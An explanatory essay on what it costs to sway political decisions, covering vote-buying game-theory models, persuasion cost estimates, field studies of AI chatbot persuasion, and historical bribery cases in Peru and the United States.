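# Which political decisions are cheapest to sway, and whether AI makes them cheaper

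## What the price of a political decision is

The price of a political decision is the least an outsider must spend, counting expected penalties, to change its outcome. Outsiders try to change decisions through means such as advertisements, canvassing, lobbying, letter-writing campaigns and bribes. Political scientists, economists and computer scientists have each measured or modelled part of this price, which varies enormously between kinds of decision. The spread of chatbots raises the question of whether software that can write, argue and plan lowers any of these prices.

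Two American decisions illustrate the range. In November 2024, about 155.2 million Americans voted for president. Donald Trump's victory depended on Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which he won by a combined 229,766 votes, according to a count by the election analyst Dave Wasserman quoted in The Nation (2024). In June 2025, the twelve-member board that regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles voted 7–5 to reject two rules that would have put fees on new gas water heaters and furnaces (CalMatters, 2025).

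To reverse the first result, an outsider would have had to move about 115,000 voters in three particular states from one candidate to the other. To reverse the second, two board members would have had to switch, and the rules would have passed 7–5. If only one had switched, the vote would have been 6–6 and decided by the board's rule for ties. The board vote was not necessarily some 57,000 times cheaper to sway, because a board member votes in public, answers to constituents and risks prison for taking money. Each of those two votes might have been very expensive or impossible to buy.

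### The formula

*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) defines the problem formally. An election has a set of candidates and a list of voters, each of whom ranks the candidates. In the simplest version, an outsider can rewrite the rankings of at most *k* voters, and the question is whether that is enough to make a favoured candidate win. In a second version, every voter has a price and *k* is a budget in dollars. Voters can also carry different weights, as shareholders and American states in the Electoral College do. When the candidate with the most first choices wins, a computer can efficiently solve the problem with either weights or prices. With both, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) extends the definition to parliamentary elections, with a cost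 for each change to a voter's ranking and a fixed budget for the manipulator.

These models take the price of each voter as given. To estimate one, researchers start from contacts, meaning ads seen, doors knocked on or conversations held:

```
price = N × (c ÷ e) + F + (q × L)
```

Here *N* is the number of votes the outsider has to gain, *c* is the cost of one contact, and *e* is how much one contact raises the chance that the person votes the outsider's way. *F* covers fixed costs such as staff, polling and software. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the chance *q* of getting caught times the loss *L* that follows. Dividing *c* by *e* gives the cost per net vote, meaning a vote the outsider would not otherwise have won.

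*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of winning a supporter through YouTube ads and through chatbot conversations. Campaign practitioners told the researchers that a thousand views of an ad cost about $50, or five cents each. If one view in 2,000 wins a supporter, each supporter costs $100, compared with an estimated $48 to $74 for chatbot conversations. The result depends heavily on *e*. In a survey experiment, a persuasive video had raised support for a policy by about five percentage points when measured a month later, and the researchers assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive in the real world. The median expert they consulted said 14%, which would lower the ad's cost to about $7 per supporter. The researchers assumed no such loss for the chatbot.

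The 2024 presidency must cost more than $11.5 million, the total for 115,000 votes at $100 each. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent $5.5 billion on the race, according to PBS's *The cost of this election* (2024). The lower figure is wrong partly because it relies on knowing which votes would matter and how many, which nobody knew beforehand. PolitiFact (2024) calculated that Trump's combined margin in the seven battleground states of 2024 was about 760,000 votes, whereas the combined margin in the seven closest states of 2000 was about 46,000. A buyer who wants to be confident of winning therefore has to pay for votes that may turn out not to be needed.

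The cost per vote also doesn't stay the same as a campaign grows. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and yield some 21,000 net votes, scattered across the country. Opponents also spend money, and much of the $5.5 billion cancelled out the rest, so that figure isn't the price of the presidency either. The $11.5 million is best read as a minimum that assumes the campaign has perfect foresight and its opponent doesn't respond.

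How much a vote is worth to the outsider depends on where it comes from. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the trailer, and so closes the margin by two. A supporter who would have stayed at home and now votes closes it by one. In the three states of 2024, then, the losing side needed either about 115,000 switches or about 230,000 extra supporters at the polls, and it could sensibly have paid up to twice as much for a switch. (The $100 supporter above may be neither: the researchers counted anyone who moved from indifference to support.)

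Hill, Hopkins and Huber matched precinct results with the turnout records of 37 million registered voters in six states. They found that voters changing their minds and changes in who voted both contributed substantially to the shift between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, in proportions that varied by state. A twelve-member board has nobody to mobilise, except perhaps a member who would otherwise be absent.

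### Five channels

Persuasion changes what people want. A voter must receive a message and then accept it, and the outsider pays to deliver the message even if the voter rejects it. Persuasion is mostly legal in a democracy, even when it is expensive and one-sided. The FEC, which regulates US campaign finance, recorded $4.4 billion in independent expenditures for 2023–24, money that groups spend for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign. But US law bars foreign nationals from spending on candidate elections.

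Mobilisation gets people who already agree to act on their opinions by voting, signing petitions, donating or writing to an official. This too is legal. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI models led participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The size of an effect on attitudes did not predict the size of an effect on behaviour, so an estimate of *e* for persuasion can't simply be used for mobilisation.

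Paying for a political decision is often a crime. Vote buying means giving money or goods to a citizen or an official in exchange for a vote, and nearly every democracy punishes it. US federal law also forbids turnout buying, in which a campaign pays its own supporters to vote, when federal offices are on the ballot. A donation to a politician who happens to agree with the donor is legal, but it becomes a bribe if it is given in return for a particular vote.

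Lobbyists try to influence decision-makers through meetings, briefings, draft texts and the promise of support or trouble later. Lobbying is legal in the United States, and paid lobbyists generally have to register and file disclosures. Governments put similar pressure on one another. For example, before the air board voted, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles warned that measures impeding the use of domestic energy would face a legal challenge (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

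The last channel is simulated public opinion, or astroturfing, which makes an organised campaign look like the spontaneous views of many citizens. It tries to change what an official thinks the public wants. Its legality is the least clear of the five channels. A group may write letters for real people who approve and send them, but sending letters in the names of people who never agreed can amount to fraud or identity theft. California's 2019 Bot Act requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people on political matters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the act does not mention AI, and that more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the air board's rules came through a platform that advertises its use of AI.

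A campaign usually uses several channels at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them changed the outcome, or whether any did.

### Cheap and worth buying

A decision is worth buying when the gain to the buyer, multiplied by the increase in the chance of getting it and by how long it is likely to last, exceeds the price. A zoning vote in a small town may be among the cheapest decisions to sway but worth nothing to an outsider who owns no land there. The presidency can attract billions even if it is the most expensive decision in the country.

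The air board's vote shows how hard it is to pin down the gain from a decision. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and save $25 billion in health costs, CalMatters reported. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, members who voted against the rules put the cost at $7 billion for 17 million people. Both sums are spread over a whole region and several decades, so no single buyer would gain either one. A gas utility or an appliance maker would care only about its own share.

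Political decisions also differ in how long they last. After rejecting the rules, the same board voted 7–4 to send them back to a committee, which could return a new version the following year. Anyone hoping to block the rules permanently had only delayed them. A presidential term lasts four years, and some of a president's decisions, such as appointing judges, have effects that last much longer.

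Delay can still be valuable. In a similar fight in the San Francisco Bay Area, the oil company Chevron gave $150,000 to a group that opposed rules phasing out gas water heaters and was accused of using AI (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). The group claimed victory when regulators recommended a postponement. The $150,000 is one donor's contribution, not the price of the decision, because other people also spent money and the regulators may have had their own reasons. Still, it is far less than the billions spent on a national race.

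### Which costs AI might lower

An AI-enabled actor is a person, firm, campaign or state that uses AI to influence political decisions. AI seems able to cut the cost of four parts of this work: writing, conversation, targeting and coordination.

The case is clearest for writing. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) concluded from the early trials that the main contribution of language models was to produce persuasive text quickly and cheaply, at about the level of human writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later found that AI had an advantage over skilled people in conversation, which it links to the amount of information the AI delivers. This advantage would mean that AI raises *e* as well as lowering *c*.

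Targeting includes both tailoring a message to its reader and working out whom to approach. AI makes tailoring nearly free, but tailoring seems to help little. None of the three trials that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed found that tailored messages worked significantly better than untailored ones, and PsyPost (2026) reported a newer experiment with the same result. Those trials did not test the choice of whom to approach, which may matter more when a decision depends on two people.

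On coordination, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will have its largest political effects where it lets actors with few resources produce and monitor more, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion are unlikely to become much easier to achieve.

AI may barely reduce other costs, especially the cost of getting attention. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, each conversation cost them $3.68, of which the AI accounted for about five cents, or little more than 1%. Nearly all the rest was exposure cost, the cost of getting someone to see or hear a message. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive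 than average ones.

The best test so far of whether AI can get around this is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation held inside a survey. Even after the researchers changed the platform to bring up economic topics more often, 40% of the stealth group never came across the subject.

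Political outreach can also reduce trust in its sponsor, and AI might increase that loss. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge campaign outreach by a human or by a chatbot. The chatbot version lowered opinions of the sponsoring organisation by about half a point on a seven-point scale, though people were no less willing to take part. Participants only read a description of the outreach, which told them plainly that AI was involved. A sponsor that hides its use of AI loses trust in this way only if someone finds out.

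The remaining components are access and legal risk. An official has limited time for meetings, no matter how many requests software can draft. The penalty for bribery is the same whether a person or software makes the offer, but automation could raise or lower the chance of detection.

So cheaper writing might matter a great deal for a decision that depends on sending many letters, but hardly at all for one that depends on reaching millions of uninterested people. The effect also depends on who gets the tools. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that cheap persuasion will help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but also that it will concentrate influence among the already powerful or the companies that supply the AI. If both sides of a contest save equally, the price of winning may not fall at all.

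### What the evidence can show

Formal models can be used to find the cheapest way to sway a decision if the prices are known, but they can't supply the prices. Survey experiments measure a message's effect on people who have agreed to receive it, while field experiments measure the effect that remains when people are free to ignore it. Velez and colleagues found a tenfold gap between the two, so survey results are a poor substitute for field results. Turnout and election records cover millions of real votes but seldom reveal what caused a change. Spending disclosures show what people paid legally but contain little about what they got for it, and court records of bribery cover only those who were caught.

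Individual cases are the hardest to interpret. The air board's vote followed thousands of emails, a five-hour hearing, a threatened federal lawsuit and real worry about household costs, and any of these could have changed the two deciding votes.

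## Economic models of buying votes and committees

In several economic models, an outsider can sometimes bribe a whole committee for less than any one member would charge alone, even though there are more people to pay. These models use game theory, which works out what each person would do given what the others do. "Bribe" in this literature covers favours as well as cash. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) gives the example of a NASA research facility that President Lyndon Johnson offered a congressman from Indiana in return for support on the Civil Rights Act.

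### A committee that sells for pennies

In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it at a very low price and cover it with houses, and needs two of the three to vote yes. Each neighbour would lose 1 (say, $10,000) if the sale went through. Without bribes, they would vote no.

If the land had a single owner, the developer would have to pay that owner slightly more than 1. With three owners, she can promise each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus 1 more if the vote is pivotal, meaning that the sale would have failed without it. One neighbour's payoffs then depend on the other two as follows:

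| The other two neighbours | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | A penny |
| One votes yes, one votes no | 0 | A penny (a loss of 1, and a payment of 1 plus a penny) |
| Both vote yes | −1 | −1 plus a penny |

Voting yes is better by a penny in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes whatever they expect of each other, and the sale passes 3–0. It would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted no, so nobody's vote was pivotal and the developer owes three pennies in total.

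Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't protect the neighbours, because each would still gain a penny by breaking the promise. The developer gets the land however little she stands to gain, even if it is worth only 0.1 to her and costs the neighbours 3. Dal Bó shows that the scheme works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer must compensate everyone in full.

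The scheme requires the developer to see how each neighbour voted and to make each payment depend on the whole pattern of votes. If she can only offer a flat sum for a yes vote, she has to compensate two neighbours fully, and the price rises from nearly zero to slightly more than 2. The price is the same if she can't see individual votes and can only promise to pay when the sale passes. In a committee with an odd number *N* of such members, this price is (*N* + 1)/2.

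The neighbours also have to believe her. If the vote went 2–1, both yes votes would be pivotal and she would owe a little over 2, so she must seem able to pay a sum that she expects to keep. Dal Bó (2000), an earlier version of the paper, adds that she may save on bribes if the committee merely suspects that she is rich. No court will enforce an illegal promise, and Dal Bó assumes instead that an outsider with a long future, such as a large corporation, keeps its word to protect its reputation. (Smart contracts, programs that pay automatically when a condition is met, are of interest here because they might replace that trust.)

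The result also fails when there is a rival buyer, although Dal Bó argues that nearly free capture can survive if joining the contest costs the rival even a small amount. It fails too when the members can make binding contracts with each other. If the neighbours could agree to fine anyone who voted yes, they could raise the price to the developer's entire gain. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties do something similar for legislators.

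Finally, the neighbours in this example care only about whether the sale happens, not about how they voted. Suppose a yes vote also hurts each of them by an amount worth *f*, whatever the outcome, because of a bad conscience or angry constituents. The developer then pays the smaller of 3*f* and 2(1 + *f*). If *f* is 0.5, the developer pays all three neighbours 0.5 each, still makes the promise about pivotal votes, and spends 1.5. If *f* is 3, buying two neighbours outright at 4 each is cheaper, for a total of 8.

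Chen and Zápal also find a price close to zero, but without payments that depend on how other people vote. In their model, an outsider approaches members one at a time, and everyone can see who has accepted. Suppose the same three members would each lose 1 from the measure, and the outsider would gain more than 2. If the first member refuses, the outsider can still afford to pay the other two 1 each. Refusing would only delay the measure, so the first member agrees to a payment close to zero. The second member does the same, because the third is still available.

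If the outsider gains only 1.5, the result depends on when she pays. The first member can now stop the measure by refusing, since the other two would cost 2, so he demands 1. Paying him immediately helps the outsider because it commits her to continue. That money is gone whatever happens next, so she would be willing to spend up to 1.5 on one more vote. The second member knows that she could turn to the third, and sells for almost nothing. If she has only promised to pay the first member when the vote takes place, going ahead is worth just 0.5 to her. Neither of the remaining members would accept that little, and the measure fails.

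### When nobody knows the members' losses

An outsider rarely knows how strongly each member opposes a measure. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) study three members who each privately know how much they would lose if the measure passed. Each loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and two yes votes pass the measure. The outsider wants to be certain of winning and publicly offers a bribe *b* for a yes vote, whether or not that vote is pivotal. Where the members could settle into more than one pattern of voting, Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume the one most likely to defeat the measure.

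If she bribes two members, both must accept, so each is pivotal. Each member might lose as much as 1, so she has to offer each of them 1, or 2 in total.

Now suppose that she bribes all three. Each member votes yes if his loss is below some cutoff *v*. Because losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that any given member votes yes is also *v*. A member is pivotal when exactly one of the other two votes yes, which happens with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). For a member whose loss is exactly *v*, the expected cost of voting yes is therefore:

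```
v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)
```

At the cutoff, this cost must equal the bribe, so the largest bribe that allows a cutoff equals the maximum cost. The derivative, 4*v* − 6*v*², is zero at *v* = 2/3, where the cost is 2 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/27, or about 0.30. If the bribe is any higher, a member at any cutoff would rather take the money, so the cutoff rises until everyone votes yes. The outsider pays slightly more than 8/27 to each of three people, or just over 8/9 in total, which is less than half of what she would pay to bribe only two.

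Much of that cost comes from guaranteeing that the measure passes. With a bribe of 0.2, members whose losses are below about 0.41 accept, and by the same formula the measure passes about 37% of the time. The outsider pays only the members who vote yes, for an average total of about 0.25.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan generally involves bribing at least about 50% more members than the number of votes needed, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The more the members' losses vary, the more of them it pays to bribe. When losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the outsider bribes the whole committee. For *n* members and *m* required votes, the total cost in that case is:

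```
members vote at the same time:  n × C(n−1, m−1) × (m/n)^m × (1 − m/n)^(n−m)
members vote one after another: n ÷ (n − m + 1)
```

*C*(*n*−1, *m*−1) is the number of ways to choose *m* − 1 people from *n* − 1. For committees that decide by simple majority, the formulas give these prices:

| Members | Votes needed | Paying 1 for each vote needed | Voting at the same time | Voting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
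| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 1.42 | 1.83 |
| 101 | 51 | 51 | 4.04 | 1.98 |

A larger committee costs more to buy, but far less than proportionally, because each member is less likely to cast the deciding vote. Going from 3 members to 101 raises the price about four and a half times when members vote simultaneously. When they vote in turn, the price stays below 2. Large bodies are cheap to buy in a long roll call because early voters can take the money and leave it to later voters to defeat the measure. A small committee has too few members for this to help the outsider much, and voting in turn protects it better than voting simultaneously.

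These low prices depend on everyone seeing the offers. If the outsider makes them privately, each member who receives one will suspect that she is saving money by bribing only as many members as she needs. He then assumes that his vote is pivotal and demands 1, which brings the price of a three-member committee back to 2. This case seems more realistic, since bribery is usually secret. Dal Bó's scheme still works when offers are secret, because a yes vote pays better whatever the others have been offered, but the members have to trust a more complicated promise.

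Louis-Sidois and Musolff point out that threats can replace bribes. If an outsider can credibly threaten to punish every member who votes no, she may never have to punish anyone. She would then need to have the sums above but would not have to spend them.

### Rival buyers

Most contested decisions have organised interests on both sides. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers competing for a legislature, where the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the other's coalition. It shows that a supermajority may then be cheaper to buy than a bare majority.

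Suppose, for example, that three legislators don't care about a bill, and an opponent who moves last would spend up to 12 to defeat it. If the first buyer pays only two legislators, the opponent needs to win back just one, so each must receive 12 to deter the opponent, for a total of 24. If the buyer pays all three, the opponent has to win back two, so 6 each is enough and the total falls to 18. With 101 indifferent legislators, the same reasoning reduces the total from 612 for a bare majority of 51 to about 24 for all 101.

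Both this model and the one by Louis-Sidois and Musolff predict oversized coalitions, but for different reasons. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, extra votes protect the buyer from a rival. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's, which has no rival buyer, extra votes make each member less likely to be pivotal and therefore cheaper to buy. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, corrected one of their original propositions, which holds only if the winner leaves at least one member of the coalition unbribed.

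In *Buying supermajorities in the lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2021) tested the model with people playing the lobbyists, and the players bought supermajorities as predicted. In the working-paper version, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) found that the model predicted behaviour less well when both lobbyists moved at the same time. This is a limitation because outside the laboratory it is often unclear who moves last.

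In a general election, unlike in a committee, a single vote almost never decides the outcome. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) analyzes what would happen if two parties could buy votes legally and without stigma. The parties take turns raising their offers. In one version of the model, they pay voters in advance for their votes. In the other, they make campaign promises, which only the winner has to keep and which leave voters free to vote as they like.

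When parties pay for votes in advance, the party that values victory more wins and pays almost nothing. In an example with three voters, two prefer party X, by 3.1 and 2.1, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and all offers are in whole units. Y offers 1 per vote. If X matched or beat that, Y would raise its offer to 2, and X would lose the election but still have to pay for votes. X therefore never bids, and Y buys the two votes it needs for a total of 2, even though most voters prefer X.

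Under campaign promises, voters' preferences matter. Y has to promise the middle voter 3 to overcome that voter's preference for X. X responds with 1, Y goes up to 4, and X goes up to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than victory is worth to it, so X wins and owes the middle voter 2. In general, the benefits go to voters near the median and can be substantial.

When parties pay voters in advance, the winner in the model spends at most the smallest unit of money multiplied by the number of votes needed for a majority. At a cent each, a majority of the 155.2 million votes cast in the 2024 presidential election would cost about $776,000. Real votes would surely cost more. One reason is that each party in the model knows almost exactly what victory is worth to the other, so the weaker one gives up at once. Dekel and colleagues expect that if the parties were uncertain enough about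 this, voters could receive significant payments.

Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, find that larger bodies are harder for a single buyer to buy, but may be easier to buy when interest groups compete. Size makes no difference to Dal Bó's nearly free scheme. Adding seats to a council is therefore a reliable defence only if one knows who is trying to buy it and what kind of offers they can make.

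### When secrecy helps

A secret ballot prevents a buyer from checking whether a voter kept a bargain. In Morgan and Várdy's model, it forces interest groups to pay for outcomes instead of votes. They find that the secret ballot works well against competing buyers but much less well against a single buyer.

This is consistent with Dal Bó, whose single developer has to spend 2 under a secret ballot and almost nothing under a public one. The effect of secrecy depends on the form of the bribe. Dal Bó finds that a flat bribe for a yes vote costs as much as a bribe that depends on the outcome, so secrecy offers no protection against a lone buyer who can only make simple offers. It does protect against a promise to pay extra for a pivotal vote. Vardy and Morgan (2007), an earlier version of their paper, likewise finds that voting bodies are uniquely at risk when a buyer can make payment depend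 on both individual votes and vote shares, which together reveal whether a vote was pivotal.

Dal Bó also compares secret and public voting by representatives who can lose their seats. When votes are public, constituents remove only the members who supported a bad measure, but when votes are secret, they can't tell who was responsible and remove everyone if it passes. If each member loses 1 from the measure itself and *f* from losing office, buying a three-member committee costs 2(1 + *f*) when votes are secret and the lesser of 2(1 + *f*) and 3*f* when they are public. Secrecy therefore raises the price when *f* is below 2 and otherwise has no effect.

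A separate advantage of public voting is that voters can replace corrupt representatives and keep honest ones over time. Dal Bó therefore favours secret ballots in general elections, where voters answer to nobody, and public votes in legislatures with well-informed constituents. If constituents are badly informed and reward members for bad votes, public voting makes capture cheaper.

### Keeping opinion near the threshold

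These models all take people's preferences as given. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, instead asks what level of public support a ruling elite would choose if it could pay to change people's views. In each period there are two possible policies, and chance determines which one the elite wants. The elite needs the support of half the public to get that policy, and gains *H* if it does. Moving support costs money, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

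Suppose that moving support by a distance *x* costs an elite *k* × *x*², and that winning a majority gains it *H* = 1. If there is no future to plan for, the elite will move support by at most the square root of *H*/*k*. When *k* is 100, that distance is 0.1, so the elite will pay to create a majority only if it already has at least 40% support. If persuasion becomes cheaper and *k* falls to 25, 30% support is enough. At *k* = 4, the elite could afford to start from zero.

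An elite that does plan for the future has a reason to keep the public divided. If 90% of people support today's policy, reversing it tomorrow would be expensive, whereas at 50% the elite can win a majority for either policy at almost no cost. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion where it is or moves it toward an even split. The elite moves opinion faster when persuasion is cheaper.

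Two opposed elites who alternate in power have a harder choice, because an evenly divided public is also easy for the next government to move. With *k* at 100, today's government might push support to 60%, just far enough that its rival would not find the change worth undoing. For this reason, expensive persuasion can preserve broad agreement in Kunievsky's simulations. When persuasion is cheap enough, neither side can secure its position, and opinion converges on an even split.

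If elites behave this way, they make decisions cheaper for everyone to sway, including outsiders, because overturning a small margin takes few votes. But Kunievsky assumes that AI makes changing public opinion much cheaper, and field evidence from Velez and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues shows little sign of that so far. There were also evenly divided electorates long before chatbots, so a close election is little evidence that anyone wanted it to be close.

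### Predictions and omissions

Several of the models predict that decisions will sell for much less than they are worth to the buyer. This could explain why there is so little money in American politics compared with the value of government decisions, a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock raised in the 1970s. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue instead that campaign contributions are mostly a form of political participation and don't buy policy. Small payments are consistent with both explanations, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know whether the payments change votes.

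Oversized majorities are also weak evidence by themselves, since legislators may vote together because they agree or are following their party's orders. Comparing similar bodies with different rules would be more telling. The models imply that a unanimity requirement should raise the price sharply, that the price per member should fall as a body grows if there is only one buyer, and that a secret ballot should reduce vote buying most where buyers compete. Dekel and colleagues predict that a ban on buying votes will shift spending toward public benefits, and they cite historical research linking the end of widespread vote buying in Britain and the United States to a rise in social spending.

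The models leave out much of what protects real decisions. Some members will not sell their votes at any price. Dal Bó considers this briefly and finds that if a known share of members is incorruptible, a committee can block nearly free capture by requiring a large enough supermajority. If 20% can't be bribed, a requirement of 80% would be enough. The models represent fear of losing re-election only as a cost, *f*, which someone would have to measure and which may be zero for a vote that no constituent follows.

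The prices above leave out the risk of getting caught, which matters most when bribing extra people, because each of them might report the offer. If each person approached had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% for two people, 14% for three, 93% for 51, and more than 99% for 101. An outsider who fears prison may therefore prefer paying two members in full to paying a hundred members very little.

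## Records of what bribes and lobbying have cost

Vladimiro Montesinos, who effectively ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and media owners to keep the government in power. He kept receipts, had many of the people he bribed sign contracts, and filmed himself counting out the cash so that he could prove their guilt if they turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid to different institutions between 1998 and 2000, when Fujimori was seeking a third term.

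### Prices in Peru

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties, and five others to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. Most got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. A member's official pay was about $4,500 a month, plus about the same amount for expenses. One congresswoman negotiated for about three weeks and got $50,000.

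| Who sold | Typical monthly bribe | How many Montesinos needed | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000–$20,000 | 10 of 69 (he bought 17) | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 | 3 of the 5 deciding a Supreme Court case | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million for the larger ones | Every widely watched channel | Over $3 million |

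The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had figures adding up to about $100,000 a month and assumed likely sums for another 26 judges who reportedly took bribes. The television figures are firmer. The owners of Channel 2, for example, signed a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired, in return for $500,000 a month. Newspapers were cheaper, and one tabloid charged him by the item, at $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

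A television owner typically received about a hundred times as much in bribes as a politician. Because Montesinos paid the most to remove television as a check on the government, McMillan and Zoido infer that it was the strongest one.

This inference is weaker than it looks. A price falls somewhere between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay, depending on their bargaining power. Montesinos needed only ten out of 69 politicians, so he could pass over any who asked for too much. But a single popular television channel that kept reporting could ruin the value of all the others he had bought, so each owner could demand a share of what complete control was worth to Montesinos.

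McMillan and Zoido give this argument as one of two explanations for the gap. But it means the low price of Congress is weak evidence of how much Montesinos valued it. He might have paid millions for his majority if only ten members had been willing to sell.

Television owners were also rich, so a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have tempted them. Judges were easier to pressure because by 1997 the government had moved 73% of them onto provisional appointments and could dismiss them. Montesinos also did favours, such as helping with lawsuits and tax debts, that don't appear in the cash totals.

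McMillan and Zoido's other explanation is that television can show an abuse to all citizens at once, so each of them knows that the others know. The way the regime ended supports this. In September 2000, an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another member to switch parties. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had never bribed, showed it repeatedly. Other channels then showed it too, and the government collapsed.

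Montesinos may have thought Channel N harmless because it had only tens of thousands of viewers, or he may have been unable to buy it because its owners also ran a respected newspaper and valued their reputation. If he thought it harmless, he misjudged which outlets could bring him down, and his spending shows only which ones he feared.

He bribed more politicians than he needed, as some of the economic models predict, but the bribes he paid them were comparable to their salaries or several times larger.

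### Bribery cases in court

In the largest of three American cases, Larry Householder, who became speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, and his associates took nearly $61 million in bribes between 2017 and 2020 to pass and defend House Bill 6, a state bailout of two nuclear plants, according to *Former Ohio House Speaker sentenced to 20 years in prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). The judge said at the sentencing that the energy company FirstEnergy stood to gain $1.3 billion in subsidies, according to *Ex-Ohio House speaker gets max sentence in corruption case* (WYSU, 2023).

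The $61 million paid for building a majority and protecting its decision, as well as for the vote itself. Most of it was not for anyone's personal use. Householder spent over half a million dollars on himself, including on credit card debts and repairs to a house in Florida. Millions more helped him become speaker and helped elect representatives who would support him. After the bill passed, the group worked to defeat a referendum that would have overturned it, and one member gave a political operative a $15,000 cheque for information on how many signatures the opponents had collected.

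FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. If it had kept the whole subsidy, it would still have gained about $1 billion after paying the bribes and the penalty, so a fine of this size could fail to deter a company even if it were certain to be caught. The twenty-year sentence, by contrast, punishes an individual. The legislature revoked the bailout in 2021, as the reporter Singh noted, so FirstEnergy received far less than it was promised.

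Randy Cunningham, a California congressman who sat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, pleaded guilty in federal court in 2005 to taking at least $2.4 million in bribes, mostly from defence contractors. On his congressional stationery he had listed his prices for one of them: a boat worth $140,000 for the first $16 million in contracts, then $50,000 for each additional million, falling to $25,000 per million once the contractor had paid $340,000. The initial rate was less than 1% of the value of the contracts, but a larger share of the contractor's profit, which would have been much smaller than that value.

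José Huizar, a Los Angeles city councillor who chaired the committee that reviewed large building projects, pleaded guilty to racketeering in 2023. He had taken more than $1 million in cash, casino chips and other benefits from developers. One of them wanted permission for a 77-storey tower, which has not been built.

### Missing bribes

The bribes that reach court may be very different from the rest. Suppose officials in a country take 100 bribes of $10,000 and ten of $1 million. If investigators find two of the small ones and five of the large ones, the average bribe in the court records will be about $717,000, when the true average is $100,000. Court records could also understate the average, if people who pay large bribes are better at hiding them.

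Refused offers are also missing from the records. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Peru's Channel 2, told an American reporter that he had turned down an offer of $19 million to let the government veto his news programmes. The government later stripped him of his citizenship, and with it his right to own the channel. If he had kept quiet about the offer, the records would show only the much lower price that the next owners accepted.

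The total can stay uncertain for years, even in a famous case. An Ohio grand jury brought new charges against two former FirstEnergy executives in June 2026, after a jury had deadlocked on the first set. The new charges allege that they also bribed a utility regulator, according to Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial*. No court has convicted them.

### Aid and votes in international bodies

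Governments can pay each other in foreign aid, which is legal and which many donors report, so researchers can study it without relying on cases where someone was caught. Ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that a country's aid from the United States rises by 59% when it takes one of these seats, and its aid from the UN by 8%.

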